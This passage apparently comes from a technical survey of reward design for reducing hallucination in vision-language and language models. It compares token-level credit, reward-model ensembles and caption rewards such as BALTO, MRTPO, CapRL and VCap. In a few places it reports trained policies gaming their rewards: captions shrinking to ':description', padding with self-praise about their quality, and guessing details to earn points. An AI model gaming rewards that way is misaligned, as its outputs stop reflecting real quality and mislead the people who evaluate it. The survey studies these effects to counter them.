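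ESREAL's judge has a measured error rate, unlike FGAIF's. GPT-4 inserted errors into human captions, and the reward system penalised the altered caption more than the original in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The results show that a model can still learn from a judge this noisy. But the method only works for captions, because a short answer to a question doesn't describe enough of the picture to redraw it.

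### Token scores from the model's own vision encoder

FiSAO (Fine-Grained Self-Alignment Optimization) uses the vision-language model's own vision encoder to score individual tokens, and it needs no picture generator or extra training data. The FiSAO paper reports better image-text alignment than with preference-tuning methods that need additional data. It also describes the method as the first use of token-level rewards in such models, although ESREAL had already penalised individual tokens in March 2024.

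Using the encoder as the judge takes little compute, and a vision encoder is less likely than a language model to predict a fork just because the caption mentions a plate. But the policy uses the same encoder, so if the encoder can't distinguish a red kettle from a blue one, the policy and the judge will probably make the same mistake. Matching single words to the image should also work better for "cup" than for "left", which describes a relation between two objects.

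### A closer comparison, with text only

The best-controlled comparison of coarse and fine credit assignment for hallucinations comes from text-only language models. In *BALTO* (Balanced Token-Level Policy Optimization), Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to answer from documents without adding unsupported claims.

In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to financial questions, unsupported tokens made up only 2.8% of an answer on average. But when the model answered each question eight times, at least one of the eight answers contained a hallucination for 94.7% of the questions. Applying a single negative advantage to such an answer mostly penalizes supported tokens.

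In BALTO, a larger language model extracts the claims from each answer and checks them against the document. For a false claim it also picks out the tokens responsible, such as a wrong percentage. If an answer contains $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

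With 3 wrong tokens and 12 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.25. The positive and negative advantages cancel out, so BALTO shifts probability from false statements to true ones without making the answer as a whole less likely. Every token in an answer without errors gets an advantage of 0. This removes the incentive to pad answers with safe facts, but the model also learns nothing from error-free answers.

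For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with ordinary GRPO, using a single reward per answer equal to the share of its claims that are correct. The same verifier checked the claims in both cases. The table shows the percentage of answers without a hallucination, then informativeness, or how much of the untrained model's information the answer preserves.

| Benchmark and model | No hallucination, untrained | One reward (no hallucination / informativeness) | BALTO (no hallucination / informativeness) |
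|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, 8 billion | 68.2 | 94.5 / 95.2 | 97.5 / 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, 8 billion | 40.4 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 98.4 / 71.1 |
| FinLLM-Eval, 8 billion | 34.6 | 91.7 / 51.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |
| ConFiQA, 4 billion | 80.3 | 88.0 / 92.8 | 99.0 / 96.2 |
| RAGTruth, 4 billion | 62.2 | 93.1 / 50.9 | 94.0 / 56.7 |
| FinLLM-Eval, 4 billion | 57.1 | 78.2 / 43.6 | 88.7 / 42.1 |

Training with BALTO leads to less hallucination than training with a single whole-response reward in all six cases, and preserves more information in four. The single reward also does quite well, and on several rows it achieves most of BALTO's improvement over the untrained model.

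The verifier used in training apparently also measured the hallucinations, so the results could favour whichever method adapted to it best. Two other checks gave mostly similar results. On ConFiQA, where a simple rule compares answers with the correct one, BALTO's accuracy with the larger model was 80.2%, compared with 74.4% for the single reward. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as a separate judge, BALTO beat the single reward in three of four comparisons. The exception was the smaller model on FinLLM-Eval, where the single reward won 57.7% of the time.

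Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two measures in the table and call the product the Q-Score. The next table gives the larger model's Q-Score under the single reward and under several token-level versions. The versions without balance penalise wrong tokens in the same way but give every supported token a fixed advantage.

| Credit | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | 90.0 | 67.9 | 46.9 |
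| Tokens, balanced (BALTO) | 93.8 | 70.0 | 53.6 |
| Tokens, supported ones get 0 | 84.2 | 55.0 | 28.2 |
| Tokens, supported ones get +0.3 | 78.3 | 45.5 | 25.3 |
| Tokens, supported ones get +1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.4 |

Every unbalanced version does worse than the single reward on every benchmark, even though it assigns credit more finely. With a fixed +1, the model writes informative answers that contain many more errors. With penalties alone, it hallucinates more than under BALTO and gives less information.

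FGAIF also uses only penalties, but its value function partly makes up for the lack of positive rewards. If the value function predicts that a sub-sentence will lose half a point and it loses nothing, the sub-sentence gets a positive advantage. BALTO has no value function, so the positive credit has to come from its formula.

When the researchers penalised every token of a false claim instead of only the wrong ones, the Q-Score on FinLLM-Eval fell from 53.6 to 38.6, again below the single reward. This tests granularity directly, since the verifier is the same, although penalising more tokens also raises $N^-$ and therefore the positive credit. FGAIF's penalties are coarser still because they apply to whole sub-sentences.

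*BALTO* includes a mathematical argument that token-level credit makes updates less noisy. For an answer of $T$ tokens, and under simplifying assumptions about how token gradients correlate, the variance is guaranteed to be lower than with one reward if

$$4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2] < T$$

If exactly 2.8% of the tokens are wrong, the theorem guarantees lower variance only for answers of up to about 320 tokens, though longer answers may still benefit. Lower variance is also a weaker advantage than it sounds, because smaller updates automatically vary less, and BALTO's average gradient on RAGTruth was about a seventh to a tenth as large as those of the response-level methods. Learning depends on the noise relative to the useful part of the update, and BALTO's higher scores are better evidence than the theorem that it reduces this relative noise.

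None of this involves images, but BALTO's formula isn't specific to text. A vision-language model could use it if a judge could find the wrong tokens in a caption, which is difficult. BALTO's verifier can compare the answer with a written document. In a check by human annotators on 90 samples, it found 92.4% of the false claims, and 81.3% of the claims it flagged were false. Within the false claims it identified, it located the wrong tokens with 94.6% precision. For descriptions of photographs, the best detector in Jin and colleagues' tests reached an F1 score of only about 45 for whole spans.

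Labelling errors would therefore be more common with images, and BALTO is sensitive to them. On FinLLM-Eval, leaving 20% of the wrong tokens unmarked lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong lowered it to 33.2. The second change affects far more tokens, since most of an answer is correct, so one false alarm isn't necessarily more harmful than one missed error. But a detector that flags a fifth of the true statements in a caption as wrong would probably make BALTO worse than a whole-response reward.

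## Does it help to combine several reward models?

BALTO's tests with corrupted labels showed that a judge's mistakes can quickly cancel out the benefit of precise credit. One remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble. The models can be either copies or specialists, and disagreement between their scores means something different in each case.

Copies of a reward model are trained on the same task with different random seeds or different parts of the data. If one copy scores the kettle caption 9 and another scores it 3, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

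Specialized reward models check for different errors. FGAIF, for example, uses separate models for objects, attributes and relations. If the kettle in an image isn't blue, the object model can correctly accept "A blue kettle stands on the counter" while the attribute model correctly rejects it. A rule that treated this disagreement as uncertainty would discard useful information.

### Rules for combining scores

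Suppose three reward models score four captions of the same photograph from 0 to 10. The table shows four ways to combine their scores, with the winning caption under each rule in bold.

| Caption | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus a quarter of the variance | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 4 | **8.0** | 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| B | 8, 8, 5 | 7.0 | 5 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6.0 | 6.0 |
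| D | 3, 3, 9 | 5.0 | 3 | 3.0 | **6.6** |

The mean picks caption A, although one model gives it a low score. If the two scores of 10 are mistakes, the policy will learn to repeat whatever caused them. The minimum overrates a caption only if every model does, but a single model that scores too low can reduce the reward for good captions.

The third rule is a compromise. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write it as

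$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

where $R_i$ is the score from model $i$, $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. Other researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance.

The weighted sum makes most sense when each reward model specializes in one aspect of the caption. In the last column, the three scores are marks for objects, attributes and relations, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Caption D scores highest because it gets the relations right, and relations have the largest weight.

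The minimum and the uncertainty penalty also require the copies to use the same scale, and ordinary preference training doesn't ensure this. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. A copy can therefore add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its loss. If one copy scores every caption of the kettle photograph 5 points lower than the others do, the minimum will nearly always be that copy's score. The constant doesn't change how the mean ranks the captions, because it shifts all of them equally.

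Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Models that learn from separate labels instead of comparisons, as FGAIF's do, don't have this problem.

### Removing FGAIF's specialists

Jing and Du retrained FGAIF three times, each time leaving out one of its three reward models. The table also includes their version with one coarse reward model.

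| Reward models | MMHal-Bench rating | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE F1 | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | FaithScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.09 | 0.36 | 83.4 | 3.9 | 91.2 |
| Without relations | 2.64 | 0.44 | 82.6 | 4.2 | 90.3 |
| Without attributes | 2.56 | 0.45 | 82.4 | 4.1 | 90.3 |
| Without objects | 2.31 | 0.56 | 81.5 | 4.7 | 89.9 |
| One coarse model | 2.41 | 0.60 | 81.4 | 4.7 | 89.5 |

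The object reward model matters most. Removing it lowers the MMHal-Bench rating by 0.78, more than half of FGAIF's 1.33 gain over the model without reinforcement learning. Removing it also eliminates FGAIF's advantage over the coarse reward on this rating. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from detecting invented objects.

But the two remaining specialists aren't clearly worse than the coarse model. Their average rating is 0.10 lower, though about 54 of their 96 responses contain a hallucination, compared with 58 for the coarse model. They match or slightly beat it on the other measures in the table. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two averages over 96 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.3. Both the 0.10 difference and the gap between 2.56 and 2.64 would then be within the noise.

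The three losses add up to 1.76 points, more than the whole gain of 1.33. If each model contributed independently, the losses would add up to the gain. One likely reason they don't is that MMHal-Bench rates any response with a hallucination below 3, so a response with the right objects and a wrong colour still gets a low rating. Each specialist therefore helps more when the others have dealt with the remaining errors.

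These runs don't show that specialisation itself causes the improvement, because the number of reward models and the size of the total penalty also change, as in the coarse comparison. Jing and Du could have tested this with three copies of the coarse model, to keep the number of models the same, or with one model that outputs three separate verdicts.

### Copies reduce random errors

The main evidence on combining copies of a reward model comes from text-only models. Coste and colleagues tested whether copies can stop a policy from raising its measured reward while its true quality falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a cheap substitute for human judges of true quality. They then used its preferences to train five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators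 often disagree at about that rate.

They first used the small models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With reward models of 44 million parameters, combining five copies improved the true score of the chosen response by about 30% over the average single copy, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, however, averaging the copies' scores eventually led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew, while taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

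Under PPO, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced the decline in true quality but did not prevent it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing the decline required a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final score was considerably lower.

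This design favors ensembles. The copies learn from the same large judge that measures their success, so errors they share with the judge aren't counted, and many of the errors that are counted come from flipped labels and chance during training.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found that combining reward models solved the problem less completely. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, again with different seeds.

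The resulting 25 reward models per task and size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. On one summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. During reinforcement learning, the models agreed even less as the policy's responses moved away from the training data.

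Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Policies trained with either kind of ensemble still made some errors. Those trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, because every reward model in the ensemble made similar mistakes. Using the lowest reward in the ensemble worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation, a result that Coste and colleagues did not find.

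A short calculation shows why shared errors remain. Suppose the error of copy $i$ is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all copies and $e_i$ is its own, and all these parts are independent with mean zero. With variances $\tau^2$ for $b$ and $\sigma^2$ for $e_i$, the error of the mean of $k$ copies has variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

If each part has a variance of 0.5, averaging five copies reduces the total from 1 to 0.6, and no number of copies can bring it below 0.5. The uncertainty penalty doesn't help with the shared error $b$, because $b$ shifts every copy equally and causes no disagreement. For example, if all the copies are biased toward predicting a fork next to a plate, they will all score an invented fork as present.

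Copies fine-tuned from one vision-language model would normally share even more errors, since they would also have the same vision encoder.

Memory is another obstacle. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three complete 7-billion-parameter reward models because all three would have to be in memory at once. They tested two designs that need less memory. In the first, three small output layers share the rest of the model. The second also gives each output layer its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjust the shared model.

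The ensembles consistently beat a single reward model when GPT-4 judged the responses. After PPO, the version with adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, and the version with only separate output layers scored 4.20 ± 0.10, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean reward worked about as well as using the mean alone.

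Other researchers save memory by averaging the weights of several reward models into one, according to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025). Only the merged model then has to be run, but the disagreement between the separate models is lost. Methods such as the one in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) use that disagreement to measure uncertainty when they update the policy.

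### Copies that judge images

A limited search found no tests of such copies in reinforcement learning for vision-language models. The nearest case is *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025), which studies models that assemble the steps for generating a picture from a prompt. Each of its reward models learns from a different split of the data. The policy receives their mean score when they roughly agree, and zero when the standard deviation of their scores exceeds a threshold.

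That rule discourages uncertain outputs only if ordinary rewards are above zero. FGAIF's rewards are penalties, so zero is the best score a sub-sentence can get. The rule would therefore reward FGAIF's policy for writing sentences on which the combined reward models disagree.

There is some evidence that copies of a reward model disagree about images. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained two small reward models on top of the same frozen vision-language model, each on a separate half of the same data. The two tied on a general benchmark, but their scores for judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points. As in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, models with equal benchmark scores judged differently. But Li, Fan and colleagues did not combine the two models, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would have trained a better policy.

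Several judges can also help clean the training data for a reward model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, started with about 414,000 pairs of responses to images and had three large vision-language models from different developers compare each pair. They kept a pair only if all three judges agreed with the original label, which left about 321,000, or 78%. Models from different developers probably share fewer errors than copies of one model. However, requiring agreement also removes difficult pairs, which a reward model may particularly need to learn from.

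### Rules for answers that a program can check

A trainer can also use different judges for different prompts. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (Gulhane and Indurthi, 2025) proposes a method called HARMO that does this. If a question has a definite answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, a rule-based program marks the response right or wrong. If the question is open-ended, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores it.

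The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on about 21,000 questions. About 16,000 had checkable answers, so rules supplied the accuracy score for roughly three quarters of the data.

HARMO adds two more terms to this score. One rewards responses that follow the required format, for example by marking where the reasoning starts and ends. The other discourages answers that are too short. The sum is a single reward for the whole response. HARMO turns this reward into an advantage using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

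The table shows the average score on three mathematics benchmarks with pictures, and the average across those three plus two broader tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. Gulhane and Indurthi averaged each result over three training runs.

| Reward | Mathematics | All five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Reward model for every question | 42.3 | 41.3 |
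| Rules, with text similarity for open-ended questions | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| Rules, with the reward model for open-ended questions | 44.4 | 42.5 |
| The same, plus the format term | 45.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, plus the length term (HARMO) | 45.5 | 43.1 |

For checkable questions, replacing the reward model with rules added about 2 points in mathematics. Gulhane and Indurthi attribute this to the reward model's preference for wordy explanations over correct ones. They report a larger advantage for the rules, but the result they use for that comparison is identical to the one that includes the format term.

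The choice of judge for open-ended questions made less difference. The text-similarity version uses a model of only 22 million parameters to compare the response with a reference answer, and it scored within 0.6 points of the reward-model version. With the format term included, the difference is 1.2 points. The ablations don't include a run with only checkable questions, so they don't show whether the open-ended ones contributed anything.

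Gulhane and Indurthi added the length term because responses became steadily shorter as the accuracy reward rose, and were often incomplete. A rule that checks only the final answer does not reward the policy for explaining it. LLaVA-RLHF's policy, by contrast, learned to write long answers because its reward model favoured them.

Their penalty applies only to wrong responses that are shorter than the shortest correct response in the group. If the shortest correct response has 120 tokens, a wrong one with 80 tokens loses points for the 40-token gap, up to a fixed maximum. But a wrong response can avoid the penalty by getting longer without getting better.

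The penalty stabilised response length, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. On two mathematics benchmarks, the score rose from 41.9 to 44.5 for MathVerse and fell from 25.9 to 24.1 for MATH-Vision. The average over all five benchmarks stayed the same.

Gulhane and Indurthi also added HARMO to training with token-level rewards. This raised the average over the five benchmarks from 39.6 to 41.2, but HARMO on its own reached 43.1. So finer rewards did not help here, although the runs may also differ in ways other than the reward. None of these benchmarks measures hallucination in long descriptions, where finer rewards should help most.

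### Choosing what to judge for each question

HARMO switches between judges but uses the same one for every open-ended question. Chen and colleagues' reward model, VL-MDR, instead weights 21 dimensions according to the question, including counting, object location and the attributes of a single object. For a question about the kettle's colour, it should give most of the weight to attributes and none to geometry.

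A single vision-language model with 7 billion parameters does all of this in one pass. From the image and the question, it predicts how relevant each dimension is and selects the top three. It then assigns weights to these three and scores the response on them:

$$R = \sum_{k \in \text{top 3}} \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top 3}} e^{u_j}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the response's raw score on dimension $k$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $u_k$ is the predicted importance of that dimension. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the image and the question, so two responses to the same question are always scored by the same criteria. The extra output layers increase the model's size by 0.25%.

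Chen and colleagues trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each version chose the better response on VL-RewardBench, a test for such judges.

| Version | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One score | 64.6% |
| 7 broad dimensions, with labels for each | 67.1% |
| 21 dimensions, with labels only for the overall preference | 68.7% |
| 21 dimensions with labels for each, but no selection | 69.8% |
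| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% |

Unlike FGAIF's runs, these test specialisation without adding more large models. Splitting the score into 21 parts accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, even without labels for which response is better on each dimension. However, that version also learned which dimensions to select, so the split is not the only change. With labels for each dimension, selecting the relevant dimensions adds another percentage point.

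The advantage is less clear for hallucinations. After training on the full dataset, VL-MDR was correct on 75.2% of the benchmark's hallucination pairs, while Skywork-VL, a reward model of the same size that gives a single score, was correct on 79.8%. VL-MDR made up for this with better results on general questions and reasoning.

Chen and colleagues then used the judges to build preference pairs for DPO. Training on VL-MDR's choices raised the policy's MMHal-Bench rating from 3.2 to 4.2, but training on Skywork-VL's choices gave the same result. The study did not test VL-MDR in reinforcement learning, so whether its more detailed judgments help there is still unknown.

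### Sending each reward to its own tokens

Separate rewards can also help assign credit more precisely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on text-only tasks with a method called MRTPO. In one task, the model writes a database query from a question and receives separate rewards for using the right format, writing a query that runs, and getting the right result.

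Their main comparison is with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward within the group before adding them up. GDPO keeps different combinations of rewards apart, but it still gives the final advantage to every token. MRTPO starts from the same normalised rewards and distributes each one over the response in three steps:

1. It adds the information behind every check to the prompt. For a query that doesn't run, this includes the error message.
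2. The policy reads its own response again, once with all of this information and once without the part that belongs to the reward in question. It generates nothing new and only computes its probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. Where the two sets of probabilities differ most, the token probably matters most to that reward, so it gets a larger share of the advantage.

If $q_t$ is the size of the difference at token $t$ and $\bar{q}$ is its average over the response, the token's weight is

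$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. Take the sentence "A blue kettle stands on it" as a six-token response whose colour reward has an advantage of −1. If the difference is 0.5 at "blue" and 0.1 at every other word, "blue" gets a weight of 2 and the others get 0.8. The penalty is then −2 for "blue" and −0.8 for each of the other words. The total is the same as with equal credit, so MRTPO concentrates the penalty without removing it from the correct words.

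The table compares average accuracy. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 65.4 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 70.9 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Instructions with several constraints, 4 billion | 61.1 | 61.4 | 62.5 |
| Instructions with several constraints, 7 billion | 56.5 | 56.7 | 57.4 |

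On a third task, calling software tools, MRTPO led to small final gains but much faster learning. After ten training steps with the smaller of two models, 97% of MRTPO's responses had the required format, compared with 2% for GDPO and 4% for GRPO.

MRTPO and GDPO use the same checks and the same normalised rewards, so comparing them directly tests credit assignment. Two further runs with the 7-billion-parameter query model support the explanation. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response lowered accuracy to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, while using one set of weights for all rewards gave 72.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from finding the important tokens, and a smaller part from treating each reward separately.

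Zhai and colleagues argue that MRTPO helps more when there are more rewards. The training prompts for instruction following had 5 to 13 constraints each, and on IFBench, one of the instruction tests, MRTPO beats GDPO by 2.4 and 3.2 points. But the average gains over all instruction tests are only 1.2 and 0.7 points, less than the 1.3 and 1.6 points for database queries with three rewards. The two tasks also differ in ways other than the number of rewards.

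The extra reading makes each training step 10% to 20% slower. It also requires information that can be written as text and that changes the policy's predictions. For a vision-language model, this could be the statement "The kettle is red", which should make "blue" much less likely. FGAIF's reward models only label each sub-sentence, but RLAIF-V's answers about individual claims, such as "no" to "Is the kettle blue?", are already in a suitable form.

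## When each part can be checked, should its reward be kept separate?

A trainer who has checked every part of a response can still add up the results and train on the total. Zhai and colleagues instead apply each reward to the tokens it concerns, which raised average accuracy on text tasks by only about a point. Several recent captioning methods work well with a single total, so it is a strong baseline for judging separate rewards.

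### Scoring a caption by the questions it answers

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines a good caption as one that can stand in for the picture. A vision-language model writes the caption, and a language model that can't see the picture uses the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about it. The reward is the share of correct answers.

The kettle caption with the blue kettle, the misplaced toaster and the invented cup might be scored on three questions: what the counter is made of, what colour the kettle is, and which side of it the toaster is on. The language model answers only the counter question correctly, so the caption gets a reward of 1/3.

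Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, wrote the questions, five for each picture. A smaller model then tried each question several times, with and without the picture. Xing and colleagues kept the questions that it could usually answer with the picture but not without it. Otherwise a caption could be rewarded for answers that the language model already knew or guessed from the wording. Training on questions that failed this filter lowered the results by 1.1 points on average.

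About 75,000 pictures remained. During training, the language model answers several times per caption, with the options shuffled each time because language models tend to favour certain positions. GRPO turns the average into one advantage and applies it to every token of the caption.

Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately with this reward and with two others that also gave one score per caption. They compared the results on Prism, a test in which a language model answers benchmark questions from the caption alone.

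| Captioning model | Reward | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | no reinforcement learning | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | score from UnifiedReward, a trained reward model | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | score from Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | answers to questions (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | no reinforcement learning | 48.3 |

All three trained models use the same credit assignment, so the ten-point spread comes from the judging. UnifiedReward scored short captions higher, and the policy's captions shrank until they contained only ":description". The Qwen judge scored long captions higher, and the policy learned to pad its captions, including with repeated claims that they were high-quality.

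Prism favours CapRL because the test is nearly the same as CapRL's training reward. Training new models on the captions gives better evidence. Xing and colleagues took two existing collections, kept the pictures, and replaced the captions with CapRL's. The new models' average over 12 benchmarks rose from 57.1 to 59.9 with one collection and from 56.7 to 58.7 with the other.

One question per picture worked almost as well as three. In a smaller experiment on five benchmarks, the average score rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question and to 48.5 with three. The policy never sees the questions, so it can't tell which details will count and has to describe as much as it can. One question is a noisy sample of what a reader might ask, but much of the noise averages out over 20,000 pictures.

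### What the questions leave out

None of the three questions about the kettle photograph mentions a cup, so deleting the false sentence about the cup would not raise the caption's reward.

The reward can also encourage guessing. Suppose a question about the kettle's colour has four options, and the language model picks one at random if the caption doesn't mention the colour, so it is right a quarter of the time. If the policy assigns a 40% probability to the kettle being red, writing "red" earns 0.40 on average, even though it is probably false, while leaving the colour out earns only 0.25.

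Results in *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fit this concern. On HAT, a captioning test, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage from 59.3 to 73.7, above the 72-billion-parameter model's 69.7. Its factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5, still below the larger model's 83.8.

CapRL++ also extends the method to video, starting from Qwen3-VL-4B. The next table compares captions with detailed reference descriptions before and after training.

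| Test | Recall, before | Recall, after | Precision, before | Precision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

The captions cover much more of each video, but a larger share of their claims fails the check. For objects, that share rises from about 20% to 29%. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to true details that the references omit and partly to the extra mistakes that come with longer captions. Both explanations are plausible, but a reward that doesn't penalize invented details that its questions don't cover would produce the same pattern.

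In the video version of Prism, the average rose from 41.2 to 47.5. A reward from a vision-language judge reached 44.7, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 46.0 without this training. The video reward adds one term for valid timestamps in chronological order and another for length, which gives full marks to captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Without the length term, captions kept growing because any added detail might answer a question, and more than 30% of responses reached the length limit.

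### Checking a caption against another caption

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct penalty for false claims in its reward. The judge is a vision-language model that receives the picture, the policy's caption and a reference caption. It looks for facts that only the reference mentions and for claims on which the two captions conflict, then checks each of these against the picture. If the reference describes a red kettle and the policy describes a blue one, the judge checks the kettle's colour in the picture. The reference can therefore contain mistakes, so Lu and colleagues let the untrained policy write it.

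The judge gives the caption marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality, and a weighted sum turns them into one reward:

$$r = 0.05\,s_{\text{corr}} + 0.04\,s_{\text{comp}} + 0.01\,s_{\text{text}}$$

A caption with marks of 6, 7 and 9 earns 0.67, and GRPO again applies one advantage to all its tokens.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a strong captioner. In their model, a picture contains $N$ facts, and the reference mentions $m$ of them, chosen at random. The policy's caption contains $c$ correct facts and $e$ errors. The probability that it covers everything in the reference, and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference, are

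$$P_{\text{comp}} = \binom{c}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}, \qquad P_{\text{corr}} = \binom{N-m}{e}\Big/\binom{N}{e}$$

Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. With ten facts in the picture and three in the reference, a caption with six correct facts covers the whole reference with probability 0.17, and one with eight does so with probability 0.47. If a caption has four errors, they all go undetected with probability 0.17; if it has two, the probability is 0.47. Adding correct facts and removing errors always helps, whatever the size of the reference, so the best possible caption does not depend on that size.

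The weak point is the random choice, because a reference written by the untrained policy leaves out what that model tends to overlook. If the model never mentions toasters, comparing a caption with its references won't show that the caption missed one. The formulas also describe an idealised judge. The actual judge is told to look for objects that aren't in the picture, so it may penalise an invented cup even if the reference has nothing to compare it with.

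Lu and colleagues trained a Qwen3-VL policy with 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 pictures, and retrained it with parts of the reward missing. In the table, factuality and coverage are from the CapMAS benchmark, and recall is from DecapBench.

| Reward | Factuality | Coverage | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76.3 | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| Full reward | 81.5 | 74.0 | 58.8 |
| Judge doesn't get the reference caption | 76.3 | 70.2 | 53.2 |
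| Judge doesn't get the picture | 81.4 | 73.8 | 56.5 |
| No marks for correctness | 76.0 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| No marks for completeness | 81.0 | 72.9 | 55.3 |

Without the reference caption, when the judge had only the picture and the policy's caption, training improved none of these measures. This fits the RLAIF-V experiments, where the same judge was far more reliable on specific claims than on whole responses. Removing the picture mattered less than the design would suggest, lowering recall by 2.4 points and barely reducing factuality.

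The last two rows show that rewards can keep their individual effects when they are added together. Removing the marks for correctness eliminated the gain in factuality, and removing the marks for completeness eliminated the gain in recall. With both included, the policy improved in factuality and recall, although no token received separate credit for either.

Lu and colleagues then had the trained model write new references and restarted training from the original model. Factuality rose to 86.4, and the CapMAS average reached 83.5, above GPT-5.4's 81.4. When they instead fine-tuned the original model on the best of eight captions per picture, chosen by the same reward, its average was 77.7, about where it had started. Sun and colleagues saw a similarly small effect when they filtered their fine-tuning data.

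People also checked the captions of 500 pictures. They confirmed 4,137 omissions and 494 contradictions with the picture in VCap's captions, compared with 7,997 and 996 in GPT-5.4's. Fewer omissions are to be expected, since VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words and GPT-5.4's averaged 372. Making half as many contradictions in four times as much text is more impressive. However, people were confirming errors that a model had proposed after comparing the captions with one another, and the model may have missed invented details in passages that had no counterpart in the shorter captions.

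The reward agreed with the human ranking of two captions in 61.1% of cases. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for guessing, but guessing would score higher because they count ties as agreement. If the reward is this noisy for pairs of strong captions, the policy's gains are further evidence that training can benefit from an imperfect judge.

### Keeping the scores apart

CapRL and VCap show how much a model can improve through better judging, even when each response gets a single score. Neither paper tests whether keeping the checks separate would improve it further. That would be hard to test with CapRL's reward, because a wrong answer about the kettle's colour doesn't show which words of the caption caused it.

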